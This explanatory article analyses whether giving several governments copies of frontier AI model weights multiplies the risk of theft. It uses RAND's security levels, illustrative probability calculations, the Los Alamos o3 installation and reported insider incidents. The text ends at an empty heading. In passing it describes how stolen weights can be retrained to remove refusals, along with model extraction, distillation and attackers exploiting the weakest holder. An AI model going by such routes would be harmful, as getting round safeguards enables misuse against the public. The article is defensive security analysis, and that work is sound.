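# Does giving several governments copies of frontier AI model weights multiply the risk of theft?

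## What does it mean for a government to hold a copy of a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States, build these models, and each company guards the files that contain its own. Several proposals would let a group of allied governments hold, host or jointly control the most capable models. Critics argue that every extra copy gives thieves another place to steal from, so the risk for all of them depends on the least secure government. Supporters argue that allies who pool their money and expertise can protect a model better than any of them could alone.

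People in this debate use the word "copy" loosely. It sometimes means a government has a login to a model that stays on the developer's computers, and sometimes that it has the model itself and can run it without the developer's help.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

A language model is a very large calculation that turns one piece of text into another. Its architecture is the plan of the calculation, and its weights are the numbers inside it, which training adjusts until the output becomes useful. Nearly everything the developer paid for ends up in the weights. A 2024 report on protecting weights by RAND, an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are stored as a file. Outside estimates put GPT-4's file in the terabytes, small enough to fit on a few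 ordinary disks.

A thief who has the weights needs two more things to use them. One is enough specialised chips to hold the weights in memory and run the model, a step known as inference. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. The other is the architecture, which is much smaller than the weights, familiar to many more employees, and possible to infer in part from the structure of the weights. Theft therefore lets someone skip the expense of training and pay only for inference. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that access to weights can also reveal some of the methods used to train them.

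Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The owner also can't make the thief delete the copy or check that he has. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Once anyone can download a model, guarding the remaining copies achieves nothing. If one state steals a model in secret, guarding the other copies still keeps it from everyone else, at least until the thief shares it.

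Safeguards don't survive theft well either. The developer's filters on questions and answers, its staff who look for abuse, and its power to close accounts only protect the copies on its own servers. The model also learns during training to refuse certain requests, but that behaviour is stored in the weights, so whoever holds them can keep training the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. RAND concluded that the barrier to unrestricted misuse is low once a malicious actor has the weights.

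### Four ways to share a model

Remote access shares the least. Officials send questions over a network and receive answers, while the weights stay with the developer. An attacker who breaks into the ministry can steal passwords and past conversations, and can use the model with its filters in place until the developer closes the account, but cannot steal the weights from there. Two slower attacks, both listed by RAND, remain possible: model extraction, which tries to reconstruct the weights from a model's answers, and distillation, which trains a new model on those answers. Developers can make both harder by limiting how many queries one account may send. A drawback for the government is that its questions pass through a company's machines, where a thief could steal them.

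In pre-release testing, a government body examines a model before the public can use it, often in a version that refuses less. Someone who stole a tester's access could therefore use an unreleased model with fewer protections than customers get. They could also see the test results, which may show which dangerous things the model does well.

The United States has the most developed arrangement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the federal government. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* put the total at five developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. CAISI announced those in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters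 Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The official account is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

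It is unclear whether any weights change hands. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* says the developers "hand over" versions of their models, which suggests a file transfer. NIST says "provide", which could equally mean remote access. The mention of classified environments is the best hint of a local copy, since an isolated network cannot call a developer's public servers. But the developer could also run the model as a service on approved classified computers. This evidence is not enough to count CAISI as a holder, meaning an organisation that keeps a usable copy on systems it runs itself.

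In the third arrangement, the developer runs a copy of the weights inside a government facility. The developer is still the holder, since its staff operate the system, but the attack surface (all the places, people and systems through which an attacker could reach the weights) now includes the site's guards, contractors and equipment suppliers. An insider from either organisation could steal the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that can reduce the ways to get the weights out by using strict internal partitions and one-way data links, but it requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

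When a government runs its own copy, its administrators can duplicate the weights, retrain them, remove the safeguards or pass the file to someone else, and the developer can neither monitor the copy nor shut it down. An outside attacker can steal the weights from the government instead of the developer. If the agreement limits what the government may do with the weights, the government could also steal them itself by breaking those limits. RAND warned that organisations have a significantly harder time securing weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil. That warning concerned developers, but it applies even more strongly to a copy in a state's own data centre.

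### The briefcases at Los Alamos

One transfer of frontier weights to a government site is publicly documented in some detail. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its supercomputer Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published the same day, named Microsoft as a partner in the deployment and promised selective review of use cases, with safety consultations from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

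That May, OpenAI staff with an armed escort brought the weights of the o3 model to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports this from a journalist's visit there. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentioned it in their announcements. Carrying disks by hand keeps the file off any network where an attacker might intercept it. But it also shows that the weights take up little space, which is a security concern.

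On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on Venado, on a classified network, for researchers at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processors for this sort of work, far more than a single copy of a model would normally need. Vox places the move to the classified network in August, after an initial period of general scientific research, but *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) described the move as already under way in mid-May. If Vox is right, the weights were on a machine without its full classified protection for their first months there.

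The copy at Los Alamos falls somewhere between one the developer runs and one the government runs. The laboratory owns the computer, and Vox describes the laboratory's systems as closed to the internet, so OpenAI presumably cannot supervise the model from its own offices. OpenAI researchers with security clearances have an advisory role. The announcements leave open who administers the installed model, who could delete it, and whether OpenAI could demand it back.

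The case also shows that more users need not mean more copies. Three laboratories in two states use one installation in New Mexico, which staff at Livermore and Sandia in effect access remotely. The Pentagon may be heading for a similar arrangement on a larger scale. According to Reuters, a week before the CAISI announcement the Pentagon had reached agreements with seven AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks.

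### Five security levels and the attackers they match

How much a copy adds to the risk of theft depends on who might try to steal it and how well it is protected. RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), based on the resources and skill behind an operation, and defined five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Attackers in each category have all the abilities of those in the category below, and each security level includes all the measures of the level below.

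| Level | A system at this level can likely stop | Example of the attacker | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | A hobbyist trying the same trick on thousands of targets | Access controls, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic efforts (OC2) | A skilled individual hacker making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
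| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A disgruntled employee with authorised access | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | A national intelligence agency on a routine operation | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
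| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states (OC5) | One of the few operations that such a state puts above all others | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand such operations, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. SL3 is the first level that covers insider threats. This matters for governments because a holder at SL2 has not planned for betrayal by its own staff, which RAND names as one of the biggest risks at that level.

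These levels came out of interviews with about thirty experts, who agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The examples of attackers may also be going out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that AI systems available in April 2026 had made offensive skills much more accessible, even to people without special expertise. The levels still make sense, because RAND defined them by what an operation can do, but a hobbyist may no longer belong in the bottom row.

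### The disputed claim

The claim at issue is that giving several governments copies of a frontier model multiplies the risk of theft.

The argument that more copies multiply the risk of theft starts from the fact that the copies are identical, so a thief needs only one and can choose which. If four governments keep their copies at SL4 and a fifth manages only SL2, a criminal group that could not get into the first four can steal the same weights from the fifth. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its 38 routes to stolen weights, and warns that they can defeat security that is otherwise comprehensive. It also treats gathering all copies into a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections, which is hard to reconcile with sending copies to several governments. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised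 access falls to the low tens, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Five governments with twenty authorised people each would have a hundred. Because nobody can recall a copy, one ally's mistake would have permanent consequences for all of them.

The case against multiplying the risk by the number of copies is that it assumes nothing else changes when allies share. Their security could improve, since several governments could pay for a site that one could not. RAND also expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, which governments command and companies don't. Membership could depend on meeting a common standard. A later RAND study of sectors such as nuclear, chemicals and health care identified verification and enforcement among the things that make such standards work, though its subject was private developers and it applies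 to sovereign states only by analogy. Sharing could also reduce the number of targets. Allies who cannot share a model may each build their own, with separate weights, staff and data centres to defend, whereas they could keep one jointly funded model at two well-guarded sites. Not every member would need a copy, since the others could use the model remotely, much as Livermore and Sandia use the one at Los Alamos.

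## How much does each extra holder add to the chance of theft?

RAND advises developers to keep few copies of the weights and to know where each one is. Researchers tend to copy a model to work on it, so at SL2 a developer should either block stray copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the weights should be stored only in a small number of centrally managed locations. Making another full copy, for instance to open a new data centre, should then require approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most twenty people should be able to make one.

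The cases behind this advice come from outside AI. Somebody stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Uber kept backups of user data on a system less secure than its main one, and attackers got into the backup system.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives similar advice for a different reason. It suggests keeping the weights in the data centre that trained the model, and perhaps a few others, because inspectors who want to check how a model is being used have to see every copy that runs. Weights are easier to confine in this way than most secrets. RAND's later work on algorithmic insights notes that a developer can gather weights on secured servers, while know-how also exists in documents, conversations and people's heads.

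The evidence above is not enough to estimate how much one more copy adds to the chance of theft. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and the one or two leaks that RAND counted are too few to give a yearly rate. The calculations below use made-up theft percentages to illustrate how extra copies can affect the risk.

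Some security specialists object to putting probabilities on theft because a thief acts on purpose. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, answered that the owner of a system still doesn't know who will attack, when, or whether the attack will work, and that probability is the right way to express that uncertainty. They conceded that past data are almost no help in estimating the chance of one-off attacks by hostile governments. They still favored using numbers because some comparisons, such as which of two designs is safer, give the same result across a wide range of guesses. The examples here can support only comparisons of that kind.

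### From one holder to many

Let p be the chance that somebody steals the weights from a particular holder within a year. The chance that this holder gets through the year safely is 1 − p. If what happens at one holder has no bearing on what happens at another, the chance that they all get through safely is the product of their separate chances. The chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

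1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The relevant measure is the chance of at least one theft, because a thief who has one copy learns nothing new from a second. *Beyond Just Data Privacy* (Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina, 2007), a paper on storing sensitive data, expresses the same idea in logic. Copies combine with "or" because a thief needs only one of them, while the pieces of a split secret combine with "and" because the thief needs them all.

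If a developer and four governments each hold a copy, and each has an independent 2% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single holder. With ten holders it would be 18.3%. Multiplying 2% by the number of holders gives slightly higher figures, 10% and 20%, because it counts years in which thieves succeed at two or more holders more than once. For two holders with chances p₁ and p₂, the exact figure is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, and the last term is negligible when both chances are small. "Multiplies" is a fair description in this case.

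Extra holders multiply the risk of theft by less when each holder is easy to rob. If five holders each have an independent 50% chance of theft, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 96.9%. That is less than double the risk with one holder, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

Extra copies can still add a lot of risk. If each holder has a 50% chance of losing the weights, going from one holder to five raises the chance of theft to 96.9%, an increase of almost 47 percentage points. If each has a 2% chance, the total rises to 9.6%, which is nearly fivefold but adds fewer than eight points. Four extra holders add the most risk when each holder's chance is about one in three. The total then rises from 33% to 87%, so theft goes from unlikely to likely. At 90% each, the extra four can add only ten points, because the first holder would most likely lose the weights anyway.

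The effect of sharing depends on the thief. Against a criminal group, each well-defended site presumably has a small chance of being breached, so each new holder adds roughly its own full chance to a low total. Against a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states, a system built to stop criminals may be very likely to fail. If so, sharing the weights with an equally exposed ally adds little to the risk, because the developer's own copy would probably be stolen anyway.

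Each extra year adds to the chance of theft in the same way as an extra holder. If each holder has a 2% chance of losing the weights each year, one holder has an 18.3% chance of losing them over ten years, the same as ten holders in one year. Five holders over ten years have a 63.6% chance, about three and a half times the risk of one holder. The longer the weights stay worth stealing, the higher the total risk, and the further the risk from five holders falls below five times the risk from one.

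### When one weak holder outweighs the rest

Some governments will protect the weights better than others. Suppose four holders each have a 1% chance of theft, so the chance of at least one theft is 3.9%. If a fifth holder joins with a 10% chance, the total rises to 13.5%. A new holder adds its own chance of theft multiplied by the chance that no other holder suffers one, in this case 10% of 96.1%, or 9.6 percentage points.

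Improving security at the weak holder then reduces the group's risk far more than improving it at the others. Cutting the weak holder's risk from 10% to 1% would lower the group's risk from 13.5% to 4.9%. Halving the risk at each of the other four would lower it only to 11.8%, and might cost far more.

In a large group of similar holders, the weakest matters much less. If twenty holders each have a 1% chance of theft and one has a 2% chance, their joint risk is 19.8%. Raising the weakest to the standard of the others lowers it only to 19.0%, because most of the risk comes from the number of holders. A rough test of which matters more is to compare the weakest holder's chance of theft with the sum of the others' chances. It takes eleven holders at 1% to match a single holder at 10%.

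Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because the risk depends on both the weakest holder's security and the number of holders. The chance of theft from the group is at least as high as the chance of theft from its least secure holder. But that holder largely determines the total only if it is much less secure than the rest, and ten excellent holders are still riskier than two. Most proposals involve a handful of allies, and in a group that small, a tenfold gap in security matters more than the number of holders. Finding out whether gaps that large exist requires evidence about particular holders, which the formula doesn't provide.

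### One flaw, several holders

The formula assumes that thefts from different holders are independent. Littlewood and Strigini, who studied software reliability before security, thought claims of independence were hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct. Engineers sometimes have different teams write the same program to avoid shared faults, but in experiments the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

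Allied governments would share much more than such teams do. They would probably buy their chips from the same few makers and run much of the same software. RAND distinguishes flaws in one target's own systems from flaws in widely used products, which strong attackers look for because they can reuse them. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for example, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. RAND cites an earlier finding that after an exploit developer finds a flaw, a median of five years passes before an outsider finds it too. An attacker who has already found such a flaw can use it on another target at little extra cost, although each use risks exposing it.

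Suppose five holders each face a 2% chance of theft, half from one flaw they all share and half from weaknesses of their own. The weights stay safe only if nobody exploits the shared flaw or any holder's own weaknesses, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99⁵, or 5.9%. If the risks were wholly separate, it would be 9.6%. If the entire 2% came from a shared flaw, five holders would be no riskier than one.

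For a given level of risk at each holder, the more the holders' risks overlap, the lower the chance that at least one copy is stolen. Common-cause failure usually has the opposite effect. An engineer installs a backup pump to work when the main pump fails, so a fault that stops both is the worst case. With copies of a secret, losing one copy is already the worst case, so a fault that exposes them all at once is no worse than a fault that exposes one, and separate faults would create more chances for a theft.

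A thief has to get through every layer of one holder's defences, so those layers should differ, or one trick may open them all. But the thief needs to breach only one holder to steal the weights, so the holders' sites should be alike. If five sites use five different products, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one site has such a flaw is 4.9%, compared with 1% if all five use the same product.

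A flaw shared by five governments is worth more to attackers, so they will surely look harder for it. But in the 2% example, the shared flaw would have to become nearly five times as likely before the common design lost its advantage over separate ones. This comparison no longer holds if allies standardise on a bad product, because each holder's own risk then goes up.

A state's decision to attack is another common cause. If there is a 10% chance each year that some capable state tries to steal the weights, and a 20% chance that it succeeds at each holder it targets, each holder's annual risk is again 2%. If the state tries all five, the chance of at least one theft is 6.7%. Extra holders could never raise that above 10%, because in nine years out of ten no capable state is trying. The 9.6% figure would apply if each holder faced separate attackers, which seems unlikely for the most capable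 models, since the same few intelligence services would be interested in every copy.

### An attacker who picks the target

A thief can choose which site to attack. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage lists two advantages attackers have: they need to succeed only once, and they have many possible ways in. He still thinks weights are worth defending, and one reason to agree is that their owner can limit the number of ways in.

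How much an attacker gains from having more targets to choose from depends on how many operations it can mount. RAND's capability scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND warns that many attempts raise the chance that at least one will. Its OC4 attackers can run more than a hundred such operations a year, so they could easily attack four more targets. At OC5, even the strongest states can run only a handful. The table compares an attacker who tries every holder once with one who can make only one attempt and picks the easiest holder.

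| Holders (illustrative yearly chances) | Attacker tries every holder | Attacker tries only the easiest |
|---|---|---|
| One at 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Five at 1% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Four at 1%, one at 10% | 13.5% | 10% |
| Five at 10% | 41% | 10% |

If an attacker can make only one attempt, the least secure holder sets the risk for all. An extra holder adds risk only if it is less secure than the others, in which case the group's risk rises to that holder's level. If four governments each have a 1% chance of theft when attacked, adding a fifth at 1% would leave the overall risk at 1%, while adding a fifth at 10% would raise it to 10%.

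Part of the rise in the other column comes from assuming that the attacker makes more attempts when there are more holders. Five holders at 2% each give a 9.6% chance of theft only if someone makes five attempts, one on each holder. Five attempts on a single holder, each with a 2% chance of success, would also give 9.6%. On these assumptions, the chance of theft depends only on the number of attempts, however many equally secure holders there are.

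Repeated attempts on one target probably don't keep the same odds, though, because the attacker tries his best idea first and each failure may alert the defenders. If his chance of success at one holder starts at 2% and halves with each attempt, five attempts give him a 3.8% chance overall. One attempt at each of five holders, at 2% each, would give him 9.6%. More holders therefore help even an attacker with a fixed budget, unless they warn each other quickly enough to remove the advantage of moving to a new target.

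In other cases, learning about the target takes most of the effort. RAND describes OC5 operations as the work of dedicated teams that tailor their research to each organisation. An attacker who has done this work would rather stay with one target than start again elsewhere, so a larger group of holders helps mainly by offering a better first target.

More holders may also give an attacker more chances to strike when security is weak. Security varies from week to week, as people leave, move systems or set something up wrongly. One expert told RAND that on classified networks, which are supposed to be cut off from the internet, unintended communications happened about 300 times a year. Suppose each holder independently has a 10% chance of being badly exposed in any given month. An attacker would then find an opening in 10% of months with one holder and 41% with five, even if the average holder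 is no less secure, because he can target whichever one is exposed.

The same goes for people. RAND notes that states sometimes train agents before choosing an organisation to infiltrate, since many employers look for similar candidates. Someone who fails to get a job at the developer might get one at a ministry in another country. Extra holders also differ in language, pay, politics and how they would likely respond to a caught spy, and an attacker can choose a target on any of these grounds. A single yearly percentage leaves out these differences, which is one reason to treat "five holders at 2%" as an optimistic estimate of the risk.

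### What counts as one more holder

So far this section has counted each government as one unit, but a developer's own copies aren't all in one place. A model with many customers runs on many machines, often in several data centres and sometimes on another company's computers. In October 2023 OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

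A developer with twenty data centres runs less than twenty times the theft risk of a developer with one, because the same administrators run all the sites, the same software controls who can log in, and the same security team watches them. Most ways to steal the weights go through those shared parts, so each extra site adds mainly the risks of its particular building. Counting every site as a full holder would therefore overstate the risk from the developer's own sites and make the risk added by a government site look small by comparison.

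Each holder's risk can be split into a part for the organisation and a part for each site. Suppose a developer's staff, accounts, software and suppliers together create a 2% chance of theft a year, and each site adds 0.05 percentage points for its own guards, cables and machines. With twenty sites, the developer's risk is 3%. If the developer runs a twenty-first site in a government building in the same way, the risk rises by about 0.05 points. If the government instead runs its own copy with its own, equally secure organisation, the total risk rises by about 2 points, roughly forty times as much, although both options add only one site.

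Four governments like that would raise the total from 3.0% to 10.7%. This serious increase comes from adding four organisations, and we would have missed it if we had counted sites instead. Two people can disagree about whether the same plan matters because one is picturing another rack of machines under the developer's control and the other a foreign ministry's IT department.

The risk can also be counted per person with access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that many people get access to a large model's weights because building it takes many teams. If each authorised person had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of stealing the weights, twenty people would give a 2.0% risk and a hundred would give 9.5%. Five holders with twenty people each would have almost the same combined risk as five holders at 2% each. If the five had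 only twenty people in total, their insider risk would be the same as that of one holder with twenty. A treaty could cap the number of people with access, which would reduce this kind of theft more than capping the number of buildings. The risk figures assume that an insider can act alone. Where several people must approve each copy, the insider would have to recruit or deceive the others.

Nuclear security researchers have debated a related question, whether adding guards makes a site safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more security forces may produce less security, partly because each new guard is also a possible insider threat. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful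 thought, and don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding guards.

Bunn's reply works for guards at one site, who protect the same material that they might steal. It applies poorly to new holders, because an extra administrator at a ministry in one country is another possible insider but does nothing to protect the copy in another country. To make up for the added risk, a new holder has to bring something that also helps the others, such as intelligence about attackers or money for a better common design.

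Each government with its own copy also brings its own contractors, and somebody has to check each of them. At SL3, RAND recommends that every supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material be as secure as the developer itself. Thieves who robbed the American retailer Target first broke into a heating and air-conditioning contractor, then used its access to reach Target's network.

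An extra site could also have fewer local weaknesses than an ordinary one. RAND's design for highly secure inference data centres reduces the software to minimal, purpose-built features and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important parts. If that design were repeated at each site, attackers would find few local staff with useful access and few local products to exploit. Most of a site's flaws would be shared by every such site, and attackers need the least extra effort to exploit shared flaws again. RAND recommends these sites for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects.

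Holders should be counted by what each new arrangement gives thieves that they didn't have before. When OpenAI's model went to Los Alamos, the building, the classified network and the laboratory's computer staff were new, and any of them could in principle have opened a path to the weights. Livermore and Sandia added only users and accounts. By this measure the three laboratories count as one more holder at most, and somewhat less than one if the classified network is harder to enter than OpenAI's own.

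## How well are frontier model weights protected now, and would governments do better?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had security at or just below SL3, the level at which RAND expects a system to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. In a story carried by Daily Sabah, Reuters said it could not verify the report and that neither company had immediately answered its request for comment.

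Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has looked into how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models, said much the same in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what it takes to stop a state like China. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, which neither confirms nor denies the rating.

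Gupta takes the rating to mean that the companies can deter cybercriminals, but RAND expects that only of a system with all the SL3 measures in place. If the rating is right, states aren't the only worry, because a company slightly below SL3 may still have a gap that a criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee could use.

### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic designed its current weight protections to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to the security appendix of its *Risk Report* (2026), which a security blogger summarised in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company calls this level of protection ASL-3, on its own scale, which is separate from RAND's. Anthropic acknowledged that the protections do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that chain together flaws nobody else has discovered, and added that no frontier developer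 could yet stop those attackers.

A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so the admission is better evidence than what the two unnamed people said. The remark about other developers is weaker evidence, since Anthropic can't inspect their systems and has an interest in looking no worse than they do.

The appendix lists ten controls, including approval by two people for access to the weights, a rule that only approved programs can run, hourly logins for administrators of cloud accounts, and a limit on outgoing traffic that slows the copying of large files out. RAND's benchmark requires hardware limits of this kind only at SL4, so a company can be ahead on one measure and still fall short of SL3 on another. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so outsiders can't judge how well any one of them works.

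Leaving out "sophisticated insiders" may exclude more people than it seems to. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' computers, and some staff at those companies may be able to reach the weights. Anthropic expects the problem to grow, because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security is uneven. It also expects attackers to improve faster than defences. And each time it makes its public service harder to misuse, for example by checking customers' identities or blocking distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. That would make a government's copy a more attractive target too.

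### What thieves have taken so far

The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. In the cases that prosecutors and companies have described in detail, people inside or close to a developer targeted something other than weights.

In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with stealing trade secrets about the data centres in which Google trains its models. According to the indictment, as described in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, he uploaded more than 500 files over about a year while secretly working for two start-ups in China. He allegedly copied text into a notes application and turned it into PDFs to avoid detection, and had a colleague scan his badge so that he seemed to be in the office.

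On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer over a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026) reports that he had joined the company in July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room. OpenAI staff found the device two days after he allegedly installed it. According to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), they found it during a sweep by a team that looks for surveillance equipment. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, not with spying for a foreign state, and no court has yet decided the case.

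Two days is far better than a year. But physical sweeps only find physical devices, so they would not detect an engineer copying files through an account he is allowed to use.

In April 2026, a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key to the company's models and used them outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks, the key also gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors took no weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about the misuse from an outside tip.

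The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that model weights are secure. Suppose five companies each guarded valuable weights for three years, and that every theft would have become public. Fifteen company-years without a theft would still be compatible with a yearly risk as high as 18% per company, because at that rate there would be no thefts about one time in twenty. But a state that stole weights would have good reason to keep it secret, and if only half of all thefts became public, the yearly risk could be as high as 36%.

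The one or two leaks that RAND counted are also relevant to sharing, because the weights leaked from outsiders whom the developer had trusted with copies. Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted it online. Mistral's chief executive said in 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model. However, neither firm guarded these models as closely as developers now guard their best ones, and neither recipient was a government with classified systems.

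### What SL5 would require

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for it, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of AI company security staff, data centre operators and government specialists. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

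RAND's security level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop an attacker resembling a thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with up to $1 billion and a state's existing spy network. The SL4 attacker is about a hundred people with a year and up to $10 million, and the SL3 attacker is about ten people with several months and up to $1 million. If the Financial Times is right, the two companies can at best stop an operation with a thousandth of the money that the strongest states could spend.

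Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would be held in smaller zones called weight enclaves, each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, so researchers could not write a new program and run it on the spot. Nobody could be alone in the room, and anyone without the highest level of vetting would need an escort. The rooms would follow the American rules for places that hold highly sensitive intelligence, with unbroken walls, interlocking doors, shielding against stray radio signals and almost no windows.

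A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if the other defences failed. A one-terabyte file would take about 116 days to leave through a link capped at 100 kilobytes a second. The same link could carry more than 15,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a few thousand officials but far too little for a public service with millions of users.

Some of this cannot be bought today. The chips would have to keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the chip, and deny the surrounding computer access to them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected part of the main processor, and that makers of commercial chips don't claim to stop physical attacks. Current designs also don't prevent an attacker from stealing the weights by combining several permitted operations. A government that bought the same chips would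 have the same weaknesses, however good its guards were.

The draft also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row. In the same week as the Financial Times story, the US National Security Agency (NSA) described unspecified discoveries by AI companies as a "significant threat" to encryption, though officials said the danger was not immediate or widespread. Anything too large for an enclave's data limit would have to travel on encrypted disks, much as OpenAI's weights did to Los Alamos.

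Extra holders would be expensive, because each government with its own copy would need an enclave, a secure building and enough vetted staff to work in pairs. Someone would also have to deliver every new version of the model to each government. With four governments and six versions a year, that is 24 deliveries, and a thief could try to intercept each one.

A government could skip part of the standard, because much of it protects a company that uses its models to do AI research. A ministry that only uses a finished model has no training runs to protect and can leave its software unchanged for months. But Thiergart and colleagues call their text a preliminary draft and expect to revise it heavily, so nobody yet knows what a reduced version would have to include.

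### Where governments have the advantage

Much of the draft borrows from governments. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels of staff vetting as the strongest feasible private imitation of official security clearances, and are unsure whether any private version can be good enough. A government can search police and intelligence records that an employer can't see, and can prosecute someone for leaking classified information. Governments also have officials who inspect and approve secure rooms, whereas under the draft a company's own security chief would approve its rooms.

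Governments also know more about the attackers. An intelligence agency that has broken into a foreign service's computers may learn what that service plans to steal next. Rosen thinks AI companies need access to classified assessments of this kind and specialised help from the government. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies themselves should "be required to do a lot more".

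A government's largest advantage may be that it has fewer users. Developers make money by letting the public query their models over the internet, so they can't completely isolate the copies that serve those customers. The SL5 network covers development, training and internal use. A government could put its copy on a classified network the day it arrives. Los Alamos did so within months. Once a model is on sale, the government's copy could therefore be better protected than the developer's.

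Governments can provide most of these advantages without holding a copy of the weights. An intelligence agency can warn a developer about a planned theft, officials can vet the developer's staff, and a government can lend the developer a secure building. Isolation is the exception, because a government that wants to ask a model secret questions may need to run it on its own classified network. These advantages are a stronger reason for governments to help protect weights than for each government to hold a copy.

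### What governments have failed to protect

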